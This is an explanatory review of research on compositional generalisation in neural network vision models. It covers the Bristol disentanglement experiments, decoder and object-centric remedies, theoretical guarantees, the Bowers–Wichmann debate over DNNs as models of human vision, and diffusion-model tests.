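Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) later looked more closely at the decoder in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*. They trained decoders to draw a blurred spot at a given position. The decoders received the horizontal and vertical coordinates as separate inputs, so the inputs were perfectly disentangled from the start. The training set included every horizontal and every vertical coordinate, but no spots in the middle of the image.

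When the decoders received coordinates in the middle, they drew several bumps, which lined up with the requested x or the requested y. Liang and colleagues found that the result was close to the sum of two memorised patterns, one combining the correct x with the average y in training and the other combining the correct y with the average x. The decoders had kept the coordinates separate in a sense, but they overlaid memorised images for each.

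Liang and colleagues also measured how the separation changed from layer to layer:

1 − |g_xy| / (|g_xx| + |g_yy|)

The terms g_xx and g_yy measure how strongly a layer's activity responds to a small change in x or y, and g_xy measures how much the two responses overlap. The score is 1 if the two responses are perpendicular. The score declined with depth, so the later layers mixed coordinates that had entered the network separately.

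They found two fixes. One gives each value of x and y its own image-sized pattern inside the network, with penalties that keep the patterns simple. The patterns then become stripes, vertical for x and horizontal for y. The other fix leaves the network unchanged and adds images of such stripes to the training set. A decoder trained only on stripes generated crossed stripes at new positions, and after also training on a few bumps elsewhere, it generated proper bumps. Both fixes worked even for a missing corner.

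Training with stripes also required far less data. With bumps alone, the number of training images needed grew roughly with the cube of the image's width, but with stripes it grew in proportion to the width. Doubling the width therefore requires about eight times as many images with bumps alone, but only twice as many with stripes.

These results support the claim that networks associate inputs with familiar pictures. They also suggest that the remedy can be quite specific. A bump is exactly a vertical stripe multiplied by a horizontal one, so a network that represents both stripes as pixels only has to multiply them. The spatial broadcast decoder may have handled the missing middle for a similar reason, since it attaches coordinates to every location in the image.

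It is less clear what the equivalent would be for shape and position, because one can't draw a square without a position. Liang and colleagues, citing the Bristol work, say a single solution is unlikely to cover all interacting factors. They tested their repairs only in this toy setting.

In *Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks*, Pokel and Grewe (2026) reproduced the failure and found that it got worse in deeper convolutional decoders. For each input, their own network assembles a new set of weights from a library of small reusable parts. It had low error in the missing region without any stripes in its training set, though this test again involved only position.

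The architecture in *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* did better than standard attention on a version of the composition task with interacting factors. But it received latent values instead of images, and did not have to recognise or draw anything. The interaction was an extra value made by adding or mixing two factors, which is much simpler than the way shape and position determine an image.

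### Conditions that guarantee recombination

Other researchers have asked what would make recombination certain. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, describe an image as

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K))

Each function φ draws one component, such as an object, from its own latent values, and C combines the drawings into an image. They proved that if three main conditions hold, a model that fits the training images perfectly will also be correct on every new combination. The model must have the correct C from the start. The training set must include every value of each component, though not every combination. The training set must also be varied enough to reveal each component fully. For example, if one object always hides the same part of another, the model can't learn what that part looks like.

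In their experiment, images contained two objects, and networks received the true latent values. An ordinary network scored an R² of 0.95 on familiar kinds of combination but −0.50 across all combinations, which is worse than always guessing the average image. A network that drew each object separately and then combined them scored 0.96 and 0.95 on the same two measures. The ordinary network had enough capacity, because it did well when it trained on random combinations.

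This guarantee does not cover the Bristol squares if each component is a whole object. A square on the right is then a new value of one component, and the theorem requires that value to appear in the training set. If shape and position are instead separate components, C has to be the rule for drawing any shape at any position, and the theorem assumes that the model already has this rule. This is consistent with Montero and colleagues' view that separate factors are not enough without knowledge of how to combine them, but it does not explain how a network could acquire that knowledge.

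The theorem also doesn't cover encoders. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) address them in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, which studies autoencoders that represent each object separately. They proved that a decoder will handle new combinations of objects if it draws each object independently and adds the results. The encoder may still fail, because ordinary training doesn't teach it to encode images of combinations it hasn't seen. The Bristol group had found the same weakness using a frozen decoder.

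Their remedy is to swap objects' latent values between two training images, have the decoder draw the new combination, and train the encoder to recover the latent values from that drawing. They tested it on Slot Attention, an object-centric model (one that divides an image into objects). With an additive decoder alone, the encoder's latent values predicted the true properties of objects in new combinations with an R² of 0.83. The new training step raised this to 0.92. The images never contained overlapping objects, because the theory assumes that objects do not affect one another's pixels. Its guarantee therefore applies to combinations more like floors and walls than like squares and positions.

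In *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady, von Kügelgen and Lachapelle (2024) extended this line of theory to allow some interaction. They proved that disentanglement and combinatorial generalisation are possible when parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. If the concepts are objects, the shape and position of a square are parts of one concept, so a guarantee about recombining objects does not cover moving a familiar shape to a new place.

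## Bowers's argument about neural networks, and the models that later did better

The Bristol results soon became part of a wider argument about whether neural networks see as people do. *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), by Bowers, Malhotra, Montero and ten others, disputed the claim that deep neural networks are the best available models of human object recognition. It appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which publishes commentaries on its main articles and a response from the authors.

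Supporters of the claim point to how well networks predict human behaviour and brain activity. For example, the benchmark Brain-Score rates a network by how well it predicts the responses of people and monkeys, averaged over many images. Bowers and colleagues reply that good predictions don't show that two systems work in the same way. A digital clock can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical clock, though their mechanisms differ. They prefer to test hypotheses with experiments that change one thing at a time, and they list many such experiments in which networks behave unlike people.

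Combinatorial generalisation is on that list. Bowers and colleagues cite the 2021 paper as evidence that networks pass easy tests of recombination and fail harder ones that are "trivial for humans". Their example is the squares missing from the right side of the image. They see the same pattern in a 2018 study by Barrett and colleagues, whose networks solved some visual puzzles like those in intelligence tests but did badly when the puzzles required harder recombinations.

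Following a 2020 paper by Greff and colleagues, they suggest that networks may need symbolic processes that work through dynamic binding. Dynamic binding, which an ordinary VAE lacks, links separate representations temporarily. To represent a square on the right, a system with dynamic binding would link its representation of "square" to its representation of "right". Later it could link the same "square" to "left". Because the link is separate from the representations it joins, the system can combine them without having been trained on that pair.

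The comparison with people is the weakest part of this argument. Neither Montero paper tested people, and the 2022 article cites no human data for these tests. Adults can picture a square on the right, but they have seen squares in every position, while the networks were trained on a single dataset with no squares on one side. A fair test would have to teach people unfamiliar shapes.

Another example in the article comes closer to this. In 1996, Hummel and Stankiewicz taught people a set of unfamiliar objects and then showed them altered versions. In one version, one part had moved, for example from above its neighbour to below it. The other version changed more pixels but kept all such relations. People often mistook the second version for the original but rarely made that mistake with the first. When Malhotra and colleagues trained networks on objects of this kind, the networks misidentified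 both versions as the original.

### Severe tests

Bowers and colleagues take their standard of evidence, the severe test, from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A severe test is one that a claim would probably fail if it were false. In *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition* (2023), Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue that researchers who compare networks with people often neglect such tests, partly because reviewers prefer positive results.

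In the Bristol experiments, recombination-to-element is not a severe test of whether a VAE can recombine shape and position, because a model can pass it by interpolating. Removing every square on the right side from the training data makes the test much more severe. The failures are therefore strong evidence that the tested models cannot recombine shape and position. They are weaker evidence about neural networks in general, since most of those models were autoencoders of a few related types.

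### The reply from Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos

Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, agree that some claims about "best models" are exaggerated. But they are not surprised that networks fail many psychological tests, including those in the 2022 Montero paper. Vision networks typically learn to recognise static images, they argue, and one wouldn't expect a model of motion processing to predict brightness illusions either. They add that for many of these tasks, no older model that can process images succeeds.

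They also argue that any difference between networks and people reflects the networks available at the time, and they see no evidence that the remaining limits are permanent. Networks used to perform badly on distorted images, for example, but some now match or outperform people on many distortions.

The point about training applies less well to the Bristol models than to networks that classify photographs. The Bristol models learned to redraw images, and some learned to move a property from one image to another, which is very close to what the tests required. The point about permanence is stronger, because the Montero papers show that particular models failed and do not prove that no network could succeed.

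In their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues deny that they want to abandon neural networks. Their article had recommended four lines of research, and the first was to keep working with standard networks while changing their architecture and training. They think major changes of architecture may be necessary, for instance to represent the relations between an object's parts. In *BI 165 Jeffrey Bowers*, an episode of the Brain Inspired podcast, Bowers likewise calls himself "a fan of neural networks in a lot of ways" but objects to how people test them.

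The two sides disagree more sharply about which models deserve attention. Wichmann and colleagues want models that can process real images, because such models are easier to prove wrong. Bowers and colleagues regard this ability as a bonus. They defend VAEs and object-centric models trained on simple artificial pictures, even though these would score badly on Brain-Score.

### An object-centric model passes some of the tests

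The 2022 article said that some object-centric models seemed able to recombine and that it would be interesting to test them under the conditions where disentangled models had failed. Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024) did this with Slot Attention in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*.

Slot Attention turns an image into a set of features, each labelled with its position. A small number of "slots", which are lists of numbers, then compete for these features, so each slot tends to collect the features of one object. A decoder draws each slot separately and calculates how much each slot should contribute to every pixel. The design does not require colour and shape to have separate latent variables within a slot.

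The team tested new colours of the pill in 3DShapes and new rotations of the heart in dSprites. Although the paper also mentions new pairings of shape and position, its dSprites results are for rotation, so they don't show whether Slot Attention can draw the missing squares on the right. A third test used new shapes called Pentominoes and a simplified model, FgSeg, which has one slot and separates a figure from its background. Each cell gives the error on familiar combinations and then on withheld ones:

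| Test | Object-centric model | Wasserstein autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 3DShapes, new colours of the pill | 1.63 → 9.76 | 18.66 → 180.34 |
| dSprites, new rotations of the heart | 1.50 → 3.06 | 7.10 → 14.20 |
| Pentomino, new rotations of four shapes | 1.11 → 2.15 | 5.30 → 10.55 |

Slot Attention clearly succeeded on 3DShapes. Its error rose sixfold, but Montero and colleagues report that reconstructions with an error below 20 usually look the same as the original. Earlier models had failed to recombine colour and shape, which are interacting factors, however well they separated the two. Slot Attention recombined them without being trained to disentangle them, which suggests that disentanglement is not necessary for this kind of recombination.

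Montero and colleagues credit the position labels and the separate drawing of each object for the better results. This is plausible, but they did not remove these features one at a time to see which mattered. Competition between slots can't be essential in every case, since FgSeg did well with only one slot.

Slot Attention failed on the hearts. It seemed to identify the shape and angle but drew the heart badly. Montero and colleagues suspected that the training images lacked the necessary local features. The dip at the top of a heart looks different at each angle, and squares and ellipses don't have one. If no heart in the training set points downwards, the training images contain no dip at that angle.

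Montero and colleagues designed the Pentomino dataset to remove this problem. Each of its twelve shapes is made of five equal squares joined along their edges, and some resemble letters such as T, W and F. All the outlines therefore have only straight lines and right angles. They left four of the shapes out of the training set at rotations above 180 degrees, but other shapes in the set still had the same lines and corners at those angles. FgSeg redrew the missing combinations well, while the Wasserstein autoencoder made systematic errors, so training on twelve shapes was not enough by itself.

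The errors in the table don't establish this difference between hearts and Pentominoes. The object-centric model's error roughly doubled in both tests, and its error on the hearts was well below 10, the level at which dSprites reconstructions usually look right. A misshapen dip in the heart affects only a few pixels and so adds little to the error, which means that the conclusion depends, as it did in 2021, on looking at the reconstructions.

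FgSeg could even redraw shapes that it had never seen at any angle. Its error rose from 1.65 to 2.47 when one shape was left out of training, and from 1.29 to 2.63 when three were. When six of the twelve shapes were left out, its error rose from 1.25 to 6.37 and some drawings were visibly deformed.

This success is less surprising if FgSeg builds pictures out of familiar local pieces. A model that can place lines and corners where they appear doesn't need to represent the shape they form. Liang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kamb and Ganguli that found similar behaviour in image generators, which made new pictures by joining local patches from their training images.

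Another test supports this reading. Montero and colleagues trained classifiers to name the shape from FgSeg's latent values. Accuracy was 97.7 per cent on familiar combinations but 49.9 per cent on new ones. The error in predicting the angle also rose, from 0.022 to 0.42, close to the autoencoder's 0.48. So FgSeg could redraw a T at a new angle even though neither its shape nor its angle could be reliably predicted from the latent values. The paper's discussion says that the models seem to learn abstract representations, but its appendix concludes that they do not, and these results fit the appendix's conclusion better.

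The team ran most tests from a single random starting point, after preliminary runs had shown no significant differences. Plots of the latent space were uninformative, so they could not trace errors to the encoder as directly as they had in 2022.

Montero and colleagues conclude that these drawing tasks may not require separate tokens for each property, and that only reasoning and planning probably do. This narrows the 2022 suggestion about symbols. A network can redraw some new combinations without an explicit link between "pill" and "magenta", but the classification results don't show whether it needs one to identify what it has drawn.

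### Building the separation into the network

In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 networks to name the properties in an image. They varied the difficulty of the test in steps. Suppose the properties are shape, size and colour, and the researchers choose the values "pill", "large" and "blue". In an easy test, the training set lacks only large blue pills. In the hardest test, it lacks every image that combines any two of the three values, so it contains no blue pills of any size.

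On dSprites and 3DShapes, most networks were almost perfect on the easier tests but did poorly on the hardest. On other datasets the decline was more gradual. These findings agree with the Bristol results. The 2021 tests differed in how much data they withheld, which left open whether the amount of training data caused the decline. Camposampiero and colleagues report that they kept the amount and variety of training data fixed, so their networks did worse because the test images were less like the training images.

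Giving each property its own network worked best. On average, this raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points over the strongest standard design, but required four to seven times as many parameters. Camposampiero and colleagues proposed a smaller version, Attribute Invariant Networks, in which each property has its own first layer and all properties share the remaining layers. This adds at most 16 per cent to the size of the network. On MPI3D, a standard network identified every property correctly in 41.6 per cent of the unseen combinations, Attribute Invariant Networks in 54.0 per cent and fully separate networks in 70.8 per cent.

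Separation can therefore help a good deal when it applies to how a network processes an image and the network trains on labels for every property. But even fully separate networks made many mistakes, and none of the networks had to produce an image.

*TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) is a more direct attempt at binding. It represents an object as a sum over its properties:

O = Σⱼ rⱼ ⊗ fⱼ

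Here rⱼ is a role, such as colour, and fⱼ is the filler, such as red. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, which produces a grid. In the experiments, each role is a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the grid has one row for each property. Multiplying O by the role for colour picks out the colour row. To change an object's colour, the model can replace that row with another object's colour row, whatever the other rows contain.

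The experiments withheld squares on the right, large shapes on the right or red squares. They compared TPR-Attention with standard attention and a residual network using only one layer of each, so TPR-Attention's advantage may not last when researchers stack several layers, as they would in practice.

The researchers supplied the properties themselves but expect a trained encoder to extract them from images in future. The 2022 experiments give reason to doubt this, because encoders that separated familiar combinations almost perfectly still misplaced new ones.

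### Image generators

Many current image generators are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture step by step. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained such models from scratch on simple shapes and specified the desired properties directly. This resembles the 2021 test of the ground-truth decoder.

They varied the share of possible combinations in the training set and measured how often the model drew the correct shape in new combinations, in per cent:

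| Properties combined | 25% of combinations in training | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 93.2 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Size and shape | 34.4 | 82.5 | 93.7 |
| Position and shape | 12.9 | 54.6 | 100.0 |

When trained on a quarter of the combinations of position and shape, the models put the object in the right place 97.6 per cent of the time but usually drew the wrong shape. The Bristol models had made the same mistake. Training on three-quarters of the combinations fixed the problem.

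The variety of combinations mattered more than the number of images. In another experiment, Sethi and colleagues kept the training set at about 15,000 images. Accuracy on new pairings was about 40 per cent when each shape appeared in two colours on average, and 100 per cent when it appeared in six or more.

This supports the suggestion from 2021 that a rich enough training environment might make disentanglement unnecessary. But Sethi and colleagues sampled combinations from across the whole range, so a combination missing from the training set could still have close neighbours in it. That makes their test easier than one that removes every square from half the image.

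*When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) also reports that accuracy on new combinations falls as more combinations are missing from the training data, especially for spatial relations, and that larger datasets help little. It treats this as a fundamental limitation of current diffusion models. Sethi and colleagues' results suggest that more varied data can overcome at least part of this limitation.

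The large generators that people use are harder to test, because outsiders don't know which combinations were in the training data. Sethi and colleagues gave eight pre-trained text-to-image models requests about size, position, rotation and number, but did not test new combinations. None of the models followed the requested size, and the best model drew the right number of objects 58 per cent of the time. These failures are on single properties, so they don't show whether large models can recombine the properties they have learned.

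### Bowers's position in 2026

In January 2026, Mayo wondered in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* whether researchers were starting to test claims about networks more severely. In a comment below the post, Bowers saw "some progress, but in my view, not much". The progress he meant was a Brain-Score competition to design tests that models would fail. But he said that reviewers and editors still preferred studies that found similarities between networks and people. As evidence, he described rejections of his group's work, including a toolkit of psychological tests for vision models that two conferences had rejected three times in total. Bowers is not a neutral witness to these rejections, but one reviewer did complain that it was unclear how the tests would help anyone improve the models.

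His main example was Centaur, a model of human behaviour published in *Nature* that predicted people's responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. Bowers and colleagues changed the materials and found that Centaur could often recall 256 digits correctly, whereas people manage about seven. According to Bowers, *Nature* declined their commentary, saying that nobody should expect the model to match people in extreme situations, and *eLife* objected that different training might change the result. Bowers accepts that another model might pass, but says that Centaur does not.
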